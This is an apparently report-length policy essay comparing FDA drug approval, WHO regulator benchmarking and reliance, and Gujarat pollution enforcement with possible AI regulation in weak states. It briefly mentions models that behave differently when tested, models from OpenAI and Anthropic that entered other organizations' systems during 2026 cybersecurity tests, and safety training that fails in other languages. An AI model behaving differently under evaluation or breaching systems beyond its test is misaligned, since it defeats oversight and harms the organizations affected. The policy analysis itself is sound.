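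Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why testing can mislead, including that a model may behave differently when tested. They worry more about harms that nobody has thought to test for. American supervisors, for example, ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a fall in house prices severe enough to matter. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation for AI.

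AI testing has since become more like drug trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack. Some have access to a model and others don't, and the researchers measure how much the model raises the success rate. The experiment has a control group and a defined outcome, which most earlier AI testing lacked.

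The outcome is in effect a surrogate end point, because nobody can ethically measure real attacks. Doctors can check a surrogate against later deaths and illness, and they still argue about how far to trust it. There have been hardly any biological attacks to check against. A regulator could use the experiment to compare two models, but would struggle to turn a higher success rate in the simulation into a probability of catastrophe.

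The capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Measurement methods are better in 2026 than they were in 2024, but it is not clear that the gap between them and the models' capabilities has narrowed.

### Seeing the tests

Drug trials are hard to hide because the company registers the molecule with the FDA and the trials take place in hospitals and clinics with their own rules, staff and funders. Outside statisticians often help design and analyse them. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell note that companies leave many important trials unreported.

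AI testing mostly happens inside the company that built the model. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell found developers reluctant to share information and inconsistent in what they documented, so some of what a regulator would want might never have been written down. They compared this with banking, where they counted over 60,000 examiners at American agencies, which received hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter.

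Outsiders can now see more of what happens inside AI companies, but the companies set the terms. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

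Drug companies also have trade secrets, and the FDA sees a great deal that the public never does. But the FDA can demand evidence and refuse a drug if the company doesn't provide it, whereas Anthropic can decide how much access to offer next time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further by embedding evaluators from several organizations, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This would bring observation closer to the standard in medicines, but only at Anthropic and only for as long as the company chose to continue.

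### Seeing the companies and what they build

The company that submits a drug's dossier, called the sponsor, is responsible to the regulator for the drug even if another laboratory discovered the molecule. Patents encourage their owners to come forward as sponsors, and the cost of trials keeps the number of sponsors manageable. Large companies also have departments that work only on dealing with the regulator.

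Carpenter and Ezell thought that the makers of leading AI models were well known in 2024, and that rising costs might keep their number small. They were less sure about the companies that modify or deploy those models, which often lack the information to test them properly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. These laws have made the leading developers more visible. But cheaper training makes developers harder to track, because it lets more organizations build models that would have counted as frontier a year or two before.

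It also makes development easier to hide. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that regulators could detect large training runs through the data centres that host them. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month, which is difficult to conceal from the owner of the building. A run of 10^25 would need 10,000 chips for the same period, and many more sites can supply that. The LessWrong user backslashN draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure, and fears that it undermines international proposals to control AI by monitoring large clusters.

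Outsiders learn about new models late, even when the company is well known. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts published by Anthropic in December 2026 included three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The public learned about the oldest model about four months later, because Anthropic chose to publish the charts.

An unreleased drug is usually harmless because it stays on a shelf, but an unreleased AI model can be stolen or cause damage while its developer is still testing it. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that entered other organizations' systems in 2026 did so during cybersecurity tests, so a veto over release would have come too late. Drug law also requires a company to get permission before the first human trial. An AI equivalent would have to apply before risky tests, or before training itself, when the regulator has even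 less evidence. Unreported development and models that anyone can download also make enforcement harder.

The FDA also gets a lot of help from others. Doctors decide what to prescribe, insurers refuse to pay for drugs not on their lists, and injured patients sue. A company that sold an unapproved medicine would struggle to find anyone to prescribe or pay for it. The AI Now Institute finds few equivalents in AI, where smaller companies depend on the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft and have little power to refuse their products. Cloud providers could check what their customers train, but the largest also sell AI, so they have their own interests to protect.

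### Whether the law can come first

AI meets some of these conditions only partly, and others hardly at all. The AI Now Institute's account of the FDA suggests that for drugs, the law came first and the conditions followed, so their absence may not be a strong reason to wait. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, AI is opaque partly because nobody has made its developers produce the evidence.

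Carpenter and Ezell accept much of this. They note that the law helps define the regulated drug, that registration makes trials visible, and that regulation leads companies to set up the departments that regulators then deal with. The disagreement is only about whether a duty to test can also produce tests that work.

The American history offers some evidence on both sides:

| Year | What prompted the law | What it added |
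|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Journalists' exposés of dangerous "patent medicines" | Labelling rules, inspection and the power to remove products already on sale |
| 1938 | A poisonous sulfanilamide elixir that killed more than 100 people | Proof of safety before a company could market a drug |
| 1962 | Birth defects caused by thalidomide | Proof that the drug works |

For 32 years, the federal government regulated most medicines without the power to veto their sale, although it had something like that power over vaccines from 1902. Inspectors and labelling rules came first, which supports the idea that a government can begin with light regulation and build up its knowledge of an industry. The 1938 law then made companies produce safety evidence they had not needed before. That law had already proved useful by the time of the 1962 amendment, because the FDA had refused to approve thalidomide while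 regulators in other countries allowed it.

But the duty to test was only one source of the science. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, much of it outside the agency. The National Cancer Institute, for example, was critical to the FDA's approach to testing in phases. Companies did not legally have to prove effectiveness, which is harder to establish than acute poisoning, until 56 years after the first law. One country's history can't show what would have happened without the laws, but this one is consistent with the view that the law made companies produce and share evidence, while the methods came from a scientific community that the law encouraged but did not control.

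California is now trying a version of the 1906 approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policies. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. It was passed only about a year ago, so it is too early to judge the result. But it did not cover the OpenAI hack, one of the most informative incidents so far, which is a bad sign for a law meant to gather evidence. The conditions affect one another here, since a poor definition of the product also reduces what the regulator learns.

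The early FDA could learn from disasters, but an AI regulator may not be able to. After elixir sulfanilamide killed over a hundred people, Congress changed the law. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI harms might leave a society unable to recover and legislate afterwards. This is a reason to require tests early, even though they will be poor at first, as long as officials do not mistake a completed test for proof of safety.

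### What a weak state could create

A government with few resources could create several of the conditions that approval needs by law. It could copy another country's definition of a covered model, require developers to register before selling to its ministries, banks or hospitals, and demand their test records. Public purchasing is especially useful because the state can reject a product without having to police the whole market.

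Paying for the reviewers would be harder. The FDA, which also oversees food and much else, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicants fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work. Fees would suit a state that cannot raise enough tax, but they could let the industry capture the regulator. The FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how it will use the money, and reports to companies on whether it has met its deadlines.

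Other conditions have to exist before a small agency can make approval work. It cannot create a science of AI risk on its own or observe development in California or Beijing, and it needs companies that want its approval. Suppose a developer would earn $3 million a year in a country, and the required tests cost $50 million. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the earnings are worth $30 million even if they last forever, so the developer would do better to leave. If a larger market has already made it run the same tests, the extra cost is small, so the threat of a veto can influence the developer. Many countries without a strong medicines agency rely on tests done for larger markets when they use foreign regulators' work.

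The incentive to behave well also depends on the company believing the agency will still be able to veto its next product. A government that overrules its regulator for a favoured investor removes much of that incentive. The same limited commitment undermined infrastructure contracts in Latin America, and a new statute does little to fix it.

A weak state has the best chance of making approval work for particular uses of AI, such as a tool that reads chest X-rays in public hospitals. The product has a stated purpose, the seller must sign a contract, and doctors can compare its readings with confirmed diagnoses. The AI Now Institute finds that FDA-style review fits applications much better than the general-purpose models they are built on, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. Requiring approval for the X-ray tool would protect patients from a bad product, but it would not stop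 the underlying model from helping someone design a weapon.

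## Relying on another country's regulator

Most medicines agencies cannot review a new drug as thoroughly as the FDA does, but they seldom have to. A drug sold in Lusaka contains the same molecule that patients took in the trials, so an agency with a few reviewers can start from the work of a better-equipped regulator. Regulators call this reliance. The agency gives significant weight to the other regulator's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision.

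A rough calculation shows why it makes sense. Suppose a foreign regulator wrongly passes one product in 100, a small agency that repeated the whole review would catch a tenth of those mistakes, and each mistake would do $20 million of damage in the country. Repeating the review prevents, on average,

0.01 × 0.1 × $20 million = $20,000

of damage per product. If the second review costs $100,000, the agency would do better to spend the money on inspectors.

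### How WHO grades a regulator

A country that relies on other countries' regulators has to know which ones it can trust. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, described from inside the organization in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020). Assessors score 268 sub-indicators covering the national regulatory system as a whole and eight functions, such as marketing authorization, inspection, laboratory testing and the monitoring of side effects. They look at laws, staff, money and transparency as well as the agency's output, and mark each item on a four-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented".

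The scores give a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1 a country has some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2 it performs some of the essential functions. At level 3, the minimum target for most countries, the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated. At level 4 its performance is advanced and continuously improving. To reach level 3, an agency must have fully implemented all the requirements for levels 1 and 2 and 90 per cent of those for level 3, and be working on the rest.

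A country's overall level is that of its weakest function. An agency at level 3 in eight functions and level 2 in the ninth gets a 2, although its average is 2.9. This rule suits regulation better than the averages in the AGILE Index, because an excellent approvals office cannot make up for a lack of inspectors.

In 2020 Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues put 50 of WHO's 194 member countries at level 3 or 4, 45 at level 2 and 99 at level 1. WHO had not benchmarked all of them and estimated the levels of the rest from older assessments.

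WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026), dated 24 August, probably has 21 countries at levels 3 and 4. There were 19 in December 2025, according to the annual report of WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026, as WHO (2026) announced, and Mozambique followed in August, which makes 21 if no other country joined or left. This is lower than the 50 in 2020 because it includes only countries that WHO has formally benchmarked with the tool. Including the countries it recognizes by other routes, WHO counted 62 in December 2025.

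Mozambique is the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, a WHO announcement republished by WebWire. *Regulatory Spotlight*, a blog post by the consultancy Sathguru, reports that in 2026 Zimbabwe became the fourth country in the world to reach level 4, after Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

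A regulator's WHO maturity level may apply to only some products. According to the Gates Foundation, China and India hold level 3 for vaccines but are still working towards it for medicines. WHO also has a reason to be generous, because it helps agencies improve and then decides whether they have improved enough. It has recently set up a group of independent experts to check whether its findings support each recommendation. Mozambique was among the first countries to pass that check.

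### Reliance, recognition, prequalification and listing

Regulators have several ways to use each other's work, and they differ mainly in who makes the decision.

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Who decides whether the product may be sold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | A product | The national agency, after considering someone else's assessment |
| Full recognition | A product | In effect the foreign regulator, because the national agency adopts its decision |
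| WHO prequalification | A product, and the factory that makes it | The national agency; WHO's verdict mainly guides international buyers |
| WHO listing | A regulator | Nobody; the list helps agencies choose whom to rely on |

Recognizing another country's decisions saves a government the most work but also gives up the most control. It makes sense between countries with similar laws and diseases, but the government does no review of its own that might show how its patients differ.

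Prequalification began as a service for buyers. The United Nations Children's Fund, the Global Fund and similar organizations spend billions of dollars a year on medical products for countries whose own agencies may be unable to check them, so WHO examines the products itself. By the end of 2025, nearly 1,750 products had passed this review or a faster one for emergencies. WHO carried out 186 inspections of factories, laboratories and research contractors in 2025.

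WHO (2025) defines a WHO-listed authority as a regulator that has passed both the benchmarking and a further evaluation of its performance. An agency must reach at least level 3 in the benchmarking to be listed. By December 2025 there were 41 such authorities in 38 countries. Each listing has a defined scope. For example, WHO listed Indonesia's agency only for vaccines. A separate transitional list, which expires in March 2027, carries over agencies that WHO trusted under older schemes and does not require them to pass the new evaluation.

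The list does not oblige anyone to rely on the regulators on it. In its transitional list for medical devices, WHO (2026) leaves the "ultimate responsibility and decision" with the agencies and buyers who use it. Egypt's regulator, for example, keeps its own register of foreign authorities it trusts, though it considers WHO's assessments when adding to it. The Egyptian Drug Authority's *Decisions of the Technical Committee for Drug Control* (2024) records the addition of South Korea and Singapore, partly because WHO had listed both and rated them level 4.

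### Twelve working days in Zambia

Lenacapavir is a new drug that prevents HIV infection. In 2025 several African countries approved it through WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which lets a national agency use a review by WHO or by a regulator WHO trusts.

The company asks the national agency to approve the same product that the trusted regulator has already assessed. It agrees to let the agency read the confidential assessment and inspection reports, which contain much more than the public summaries. The agency's reviewers check that the product is the same, then concentrate on what might differ in their own country, such as the label, the storage conditions or the patients. They can approve the product, refuse it or ask for more information.

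WHO reports that Zambia approved lenacapavir on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days of review, and that Zimbabwe's review took 18. Botswana, Malawi, Rwanda and Tanzania also approved the drug before the end of the year.

WHO does not compare those times with an ordinary review of the same drug, so the time saved is unknown. The closest comparison it gives is for changes to medicines already on sale, such as a new manufacturing site. When agencies relied on another regulator's work, they approved most of these changes within six months, compared with several years by the traditional route. This evidence comes from pilot projects led by companies, which presumably chose changes they expected to go well, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of several years.

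A fast review also helps only if a company applies, and a manufacturer that expects few sales in a country may never do so. In 2025, the collaborative procedure produced 198 registrations across roughly 70 participating agencies, an average of fewer than three each.

### Sharing reviewers across Africa

A country that relies on an outside body is also exposed to that body's problems. In 2025, amid cuts to development aid, 35 experienced staff left the WHO department that runs prequalification and benchmarking. African governments have been building an alternative in which several agencies review a medicine together, so no single agency needs a full set of specialists.

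The African Union established the African Medicines Agency in 2019 to oversee access to medical products across the continent and coordinate existing regional programmes. Assessors recommended 12 products in a pilot for its continental reviews. WHO counts many more recommendations from the older regional programmes, with 211 products since 2013 through Zazibona, a scheme of southern African countries, and 158 since 2015 through the East African Community. A shared framework does not guarantee many joint assessments, however. Southeast Asian countries have completed only ten since 2017.

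In a pooled review, unlike one borrowed from Europe or America, the participating agencies choose the questions and their staff learn by doing the assessment. Ten members of the African pool have also worked as assessors for WHO's prequalification programme. But the pool only makes recommendations, and each country still has to register the product itself. Pooling also creates few new experts at first, so a reviewer who spends a month on a continental assessment is away from a national agency that was probably already short of reviewers.

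### What a country has to do for itself

A foreign regulator's review covers a medicine as the manufacturer makes it, but can't show whether the product sold in a local market is the same. WHO points out that patients and health workers usually can't judge a medicine's quality, so someone has to buy samples, test them, trace the supplier and remove the bad stock. Those people need legal powers in the country where the medicine is sold.

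A substandard medicine comes from an authorized manufacturer but fails its quality standards, perhaps because it was stored in a hot warehouse. A falsified medicine carries false information about what it is or where it came from. WHO estimates that one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries may be substandard or falsified. Ravinetto (2022) attributes the problem at least partly to under-resourced regulators.

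The figure is an average over very different countries and products, so it is no guide to the rate for a particular drug in, say, Kampala. WHO also collects reports of individual incidents, 1,031 of them in 2025, but it warns against using these to estimate how common bad medicines are. The number of reports depends on two things at once:

reports = incidents × share detected and reported

A country that has 1,000 incidents and reports 2 per cent of them looks safer than one that has 100 and reports half, because it reports 20 incidents rather than 50. When a regulator improves, the number of reported incidents will often rise as fewer go unreported.

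Reports of side effects have a similar weakness. Of the 3.2 million that reached WHO's global database in 2025, 52 per cent came from the Americas and 2.6 per cent from WHO's African region. The difference is partly because Africans take fewer medicines. But an agency that approves a new drug on foreign evidence needs local reports to find out whether the drug interacts badly with a disease or treatment that was rare in the trials.

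These dangers are old. The elixir that led to the 1938 drug law contained diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent. In 2025, WHO was still issuing alerts about medicines contaminated with it.

### Which findings about an AI model travel

Like a molecule, an AI model is the same in every country, because the developer trains it once and users everywhere run copies of the same file or connect to the same service. Some findings about it therefore hold everywhere. If a model can guide a novice through the main steps of a biological attack, or find flaws in widely used software, it can do so in Dhaka as well as in London. The computation used in training and the developer's protection against theft are also the same for every customer. Bangladesh would gain very little by having a dozen officials repeat another regulator's assessment of these matters.

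Another regulator's findings about a model hold only for the same version with the same safeguards and tools. Medicines agencies check that the product they are reviewing matches the one in the report. An AI regulator could do the same for a model that anyone can download, by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the tested version. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, it would have to trust the company, which can change the model overnight. New versions also come out so often that even the six months reliance achieved for reviewing changes to medicines might be too long.

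Other findings depend on language. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in Bangla if its developer did most of the safety training in English. Testers in London could easily miss this, and the earlier calculation then comes out differently. If a foreign assessment misses a serious local fault in one model out of five, and a local test would catch half of those faults, testing locally prevents

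0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million = $2 million

of damage per model, which would pay for a good deal of testing. Other countries would benefit too, since an attacker in London can translate a request into Bangla. Small countries therefore have something to offer in return for the assessments they borrow.

The intended use can change what a finding means even when the finding is correct. Suppose a foreign regulator has established that the tool from the previous section, which reads chest X-rays in public hospitals, detects 90 per cent of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. The table shows the result of screening 100,000 people in two countries.

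| | One person in 1,000 has tuberculosis | One person in 50 has tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Healthy people flagged | 4,995 | 4,900 |
| Chance that a flagged person is sick | 1.8 per cent | 27 per cent |

The tool would overwhelm clinics with false alarms in the first country but might be well worth using in the second. A regulator relying on another country's review can reuse the two error rates if local X-ray machines and patients are similar enough, but it has to work out the consequences with its own figures.

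Countries also have different laws on defamation, elections and data protection, so the same chatbot answer can be legal in one country and illegal in another. No foreign assessor will test a model against the law of every country where it is available.

Finally, an AI regulator would need its own equivalent of market surveillance, because only someone in the country is likely to notice some kinds of misuse. A reseller can advertise a well-known model and run a cheaper one under the same name, which is much like selling a falsified medicine. A hospital can also use an approved tool on patients it was not meant for.

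### No first assessor yet

A country can rely on another country's regulator only if that regulator can obtain the evidence, reach a decision and show others the full results. No institution yet does all of this for frontier models.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to being a regulator other countries could rely on, but European law doesn't require its approval before a model is released, so it may not have a finished assessment to share at that point. The AI Act does allow the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, still depend on companies' cooperation.

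Relying on private evaluators raises the same difficulty. A foreign agency that read METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic would learn METR's conclusions but could not check how METR had reached them. Reliance works for medicines partly because the relying agency can read the other regulator's confidential report and disagree with it.

No one grades AI regulators the way WHO grades medicines agencies, although some proposals would have an international body certify countries' oversight of AI. For now, a government would have to judge the quality of a foreign institute's testing itself, which would take much the same skills it hoped not to need by relying on that institute.

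A government could still copy part of the medicines procedure. It could require any developer that wants to sell to its ministries and hospitals to hand over the reports the developer has already given to the AI Office or the British institute. Copies of existing reports cost almost nothing, so developers would have little reason to leave, even those that would abandon a small market rather than pay for new tests. They would worry mainly about leaks, so a country that wanted the full reports would have to show that it could keep them secret.

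### Whose judgement?

Critics can object that relying on another country's regulator means adopting that country's values as well as its science. The right balance between a drug's benefits and harms depends on who is sick and what other treatments are available. The regulator in the earlier example, which weighed a benefit of $1 billion against possible damage of $9 billion, would approve a drug only if q, the probability that it is harmful, was below 0.10. Suppose the disease is far more common in another country of similar size, so that a safe drug is worth $3 billion there. That country's regulator would have a limit of 3 / (3 + 9), or 0.25. If both regulators estimate from the trials that q is 0.2, the first should refuse the drug and the second should approve it.

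Defenders of reliance reply that the relying country keeps the final decision, since it can borrow the estimate of q and apply its own limit. This is a good answer in principle and the main reason to prefer reliance to full recognition, but its practical value depends on whether the agency ever uses that freedom. An agency with few reviewers and 12 working days will normally follow the regulator it trusts, and a minister may find it awkward to explain why a drug approved in Europe is unavailable at home. The number of refusals would be a better test of the defenders' reply than the number of registrations. Keeping the final decision also doesn't help when the first regulator rejects a drug and the company abandons it.

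The objection is stronger for AI, because measuring how a model behaves often requires a value judgement. A trial can count deaths the same way in Lusaka and Lisbon. But when a foreign institute reports that a model gave harmful answers to 3 per cent of questions, its staff have decided what counts as harmful. Some countries punish blasphemy and others protect it as speech, so the same answers could score well in one country and badly in another. A country that relies on the institute's percentage therefore lets the institute make much of the decision it was supposed to keep for itself.

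The remedy is for the government to obtain the test questions and the model's answers as well as the score. Officials who know the country could then mark a sample by their own standards, which would cost far less than designing and running new tests. A government could also use this marking to penalize a model for criticizing its president. Tests of dangerous capabilities need less local marking, since hardly any government wants a model to help with biological weapons.

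## Enforcing rules with few inspectors

A country that borrows another regulator's assessments still has to find and stop breaches at home. Some of the best evidence on how to do this cheaply comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with strict pollution limits and few inspectors. The state's Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 plants and has worked with economists to test regulatory changes in randomized trials.

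### Choosing whom to inspect

The Board used to inspect the plants with the highest pollution potential about half as often as its rules required. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested the obvious remedy, more inspections, on 960 of these plants between 2009 and 2011. The Board still chose its usual inspections at all of them, but for a randomly selected half it also sent extra teams, which received a random list of plants each morning. According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant was in.

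The 2014 working paper on the experiment gives these results:

| | Usual inspections | With extra random inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Plants found above five times the limit in the first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants found above ten times the limit in the first year | 12 | 10 |
| Pollution readings within the limit at the end | 61 per cent | About 65 per cent |

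The extra visits more than doubled the number of citations, but average pollution did not fall measurably, and the small rise in compliance could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The Board mostly kept its heavy penalties, such as closing a plant for several weeks, for plants whose pollution was at least five times the limit. The random visits found many smaller violators, which were unlikely to face heavy penalties, and almost no additional extreme ones. The Board's officers had already been visiting some plants nine times a year, while 44 per cent of plants received less than one visit a year.

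The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way the Board chose them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that sends inspectors where it expects the most pollution. They estimate that an inspection the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. The trial did not measure this ratio directly, so it depends on whether the model describes the Board's behaviour correctly.

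The finding matters for governments that limit officials' discretion to prevent corruption. An officer who decides which factories to visit can sell exemptions, and a random list stops that. But if a chosen inspection is worth three random ones, discretion is still better as long as additional corruption ruins fewer than two thirds of the chosen inspections. The estimate of three already reflects any corruption in Gujarat. The margin is smaller if the dirtiest plants are the ones that pay bribes. A random list also doesn't stop inspectors from taking bribes during visits.

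A regulator could leave most inspections to its officers and assign the rest at random. With a fifth of them random, 100 inspections would achieve as much as

(80 × 3) + (20 × 1) = 260

random ones, compared with 300 if officers chose them all. For that loss of 13 per cent, the agency gets an unbiased picture of the industry and a check on its own staff. If random visits keep finding extreme polluters among the plants an officer leaves alone, the officer is either badly informed or corrupt.

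Better data can also improve the choice of sites to inspect. Duflo and colleagues found that the Board had poor information about pollution, though good enough to beat a random list. In the United States, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used machine learning to predict where workplace safety inspections would do the most good. It estimates that the federal safety agency could have prevented 66 per cent more injuries at the sites it inspected without spending more.

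A new AI regulator would have no such records. It could find the handful of frontier developers without an algorithm, but at first it could only guess which of the thousands of hospitals, banks and small firms using AI were using it badly. Random inspections are therefore more useful in its early years, when each one also adds to what it knows, and it can shift towards targeted inspections as its records grow.

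### Starting with a conversation

Once an inspector has found a breach, the agency has to decide how much effort to spend on it. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite picture the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, officials talk to the company and agree on how it will fix the problem. If that fails, they move up to warnings and fines, and at the top they take away the company's licence. When the company reforms, they move back down. Braithwaite (2005) later adapted this approach for poorer countries in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*.

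The regulator normally starts at the base of the pyramid however serious the breach, even at a nuclear power plant, and skips a level only for a compelling reason. The theory is that most companies will comply when someone explains the harm they are doing. Others weigh the penalty against the profit, so they need a fine. A few can't comply because their managers are incompetent, and they have to stop operating. Officials can't tell in advance which kind of company they are dealing with, so they find out by trying the cheapest measure first.

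Suppose 100 companies break a rule. Talking to one costs the agency $1,000, imposing a fine $20,000, and a court case to close it down $200,000. If 70 companies comply after the conversation and another 20 after a fine, the agency spends

(100 × $1,000) + (30 × $20,000) + (10 × $200,000) = $2.7 million

Taking all 100 companies to court would cost $20 million. The saving depends on companies believing that the agency will go to court if it has to. An agency that can afford ten cases a year can prosecute every holdout if there are only ten. If all 100 hold out, each faces a one in ten chance of prosecution and may risk it. The same budget can result in most companies complying or most refusing, depending on what they expect.

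The pyramid can fail at its middle levels, as it did in Gujarat. The supplement's figures show that the Board was about 15 percentage points more likely to drop a case straight after a warning than straight after an inspection, even at similar levels of pollution. In theory, a company that ignores a warning should expect something worse, but plants may have taken a warning as a sign that the Board did not consider their case serious. Letters reminding plants of their legal obligations had no significant effect.

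Weak states struggle most at the top of the pyramid, since closing down a large company takes money, lawyers and political backing. Braithwaite proposed that the state recruit outsiders as it moves up the pyramid. If a company's self-regulation fails, the agency brings in, say, a trade union and an industry association. If that also fails, it adds journalists, an international campaign group or a foreign government, each of which can put pressure on the company that the state cannot. Indonesia, for example, drew on Australian officers stationed there to deal with people smugglers. In AI, the campaign group noyb similarly took Clearview AI to Austrian prosecutors after the company left regulators' fines unpaid.

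Braithwaite supports the idea with examples rather than trials, and acknowledges its weaknesses. Campaign groups are scarcer and poorer in developing countries, and big companies can build networks too, often with the ruling family. Outsiders also choose their own causes, so an international group may care a great deal about facial recognition but ignore a faulty credit-scoring tool in Dhaka.

Braithwaite also proposes letting a whistleblower prosecute a company when the state doesn't act, and keep 25 per cent of the penalty. The United States revived an old English procedure of this kind in 1986, for fraud against the government, and had recovered over $12 billion by the time Braithwaite wrote. England had abandoned it after people abused private prosecutions. The method could suit AI, because a developer's engineers know about test results that no inspector will see. But while it helps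 detect violations, the whistleblower is paid only if the penalty is collected. If a country collected only 0.5 per cent of its fines, as Ireland's privacy regulator has so far, a quarter share of a €100 million fine would be worth €125,000 on average, and few senior engineers would risk their careers for that amount.

### Measurements that lead to a fine

A machine that measures pollution continuously can replace many inspections, and in principle it can't be bribed. In Gujarat, the Board also made large coal-burning plants install chimney monitors that continuously report particulate emissions. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, report that in a randomized trial the monitors alone had no effect on emissions. Indian rules accepted only samples taken in person as grounds for a penalty, so the Board could not penalize a plant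 for a violation that only its monitor had recorded.

The next trial gave the readings legal consequences. In 2019 the Board took 318 plants with monitors in and around the city of Surat and randomly assigned 162 to a market for the right to pollute and 156 to stay under the old rules. It capped the total emissions of the plants in the market at 280 tons a month, and later at 170. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. The Board gave away 80 per cent of the permits and auctioned the rest. Plants could then trade them, so a plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that couldn't.

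At the end of each period of four to six weeks, the Board compared every plant's emissions with its permits. The fine for a shortfall followed a fixed formula:

fine = 200 rupees × (kilograms emitted − permits held)

Permits traded for 5 to 16 rupees, so breaking the rule would have cost more on average than buying permits, even if the chance of paying the fine had been only one in ten. Payment was close to certain, because the Board could take the fine from a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees, that each plant had to make. If a monitor stopped sending data, the Board filled the gap with a high estimate, and the more data were missing, the higher the estimate.

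Two plants held too few permits to cover their emissions in the first period. One lost money from its deposit and topped it up. The other had never paid a deposit and had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456, so it owed 652,000 rupees. The Board shut it down until it paid, which took two weeks.

After that, plants held enough permits 99 per cent of the time over ten periods, or 97 per cent without the extra permits that the Board granted after the Covid lockdown to plants that had been closed. Before the market opened, 66 per cent of the same plants had met the old standard, but that standard limited the concentration of pollution, not its total weight, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. The stronger evidence is that plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than those under the old rules. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading cut the cost of achieving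 a given level of emissions by 11 per cent.

Part of that drop occurred because the Board lowered the cap once it saw how cheap compliance was. The trial introduced trading, deposits and automatic fines together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The system also took most of a decade to prepare. India had no technical standards for the monitors in 2010, and the market opened in 2019.

Trading is the part least suited to AI, because it would let one developer buy another's right to skip safety tests. The deposit, the formula and the treatment of missing data would transfer more easily. A government could require a deposit from companies that sell AI systems to its hospitals, deduct a fixed sum for each day an incident report is late, and treat a missing log as a failed test. Unlike Ireland, it would not have to wait for an appeal before holding the money.

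This works only for duties that an official can check by counting. The weight of soot a chimney emits is a fairly good measure of the harm it does, but no instrument measures whether a developer tested its model adequately. A formula might even encourage companies to file reports that are punctual but worthless. The law would also have to accept automatic records as evidence. Otherwise a data centre's logs would be useless for enforcement, as the readings from the first monitors in Gujarat were.

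### Rules for the companies in between

When the Board closes a plant, it sends a copy of the order to the electricity company, which cuts off the power, so the Board doesn't need to post guards at the gate. An AI regulator could use cloud providers, app stores and payment firms in much the same way. Braithwaite notes that private gatekeepers did much of the regulating in today's rich countries before strong agencies existed. He and Peter Drahos concluded from interviews that the large global accounting firms were the main regulators of accounting standards in developing economies.

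Suppose 4,000 businesses sell AI services in a country, and its 20 inspectors can each carry out ten inspections a year. Each business would be inspected once every 20 years. If nearly all the businesses depend on the same ten intermediaries, the inspectors could inspect each intermediary 20 times a year, or inspect each one twice and use the other 180 inspections on businesses that look suspicious.

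Intermediaries are also easier to deter. Suppose an illegal app earns its developer $5 million and the app store $50,000 in commission. If each has a 10 per cent chance of having to pay a fine, the deterrence condition requires a fine of $50 million for the developer but only $500,000 for the store. The store probably also has assets in the country, while the developer may have none.

Each kind of intermediary sees a different part of the business and leaves a different way round:

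| Intermediary | What it can check | What it can do | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Who rents large numbers of chips, and for how long | Report the customer or end the service | Use its own chips or a provider abroad |
| App store | Who publishes an app, and what it claims to do | Remove the app in one country | Offer the service on a website |
| Payment firm | Who receives the money | Stop the payments | Give the service away or take cryptocurrency |
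| Public buyer | Test records and contract terms | Refuse to buy | Sell only to private customers |

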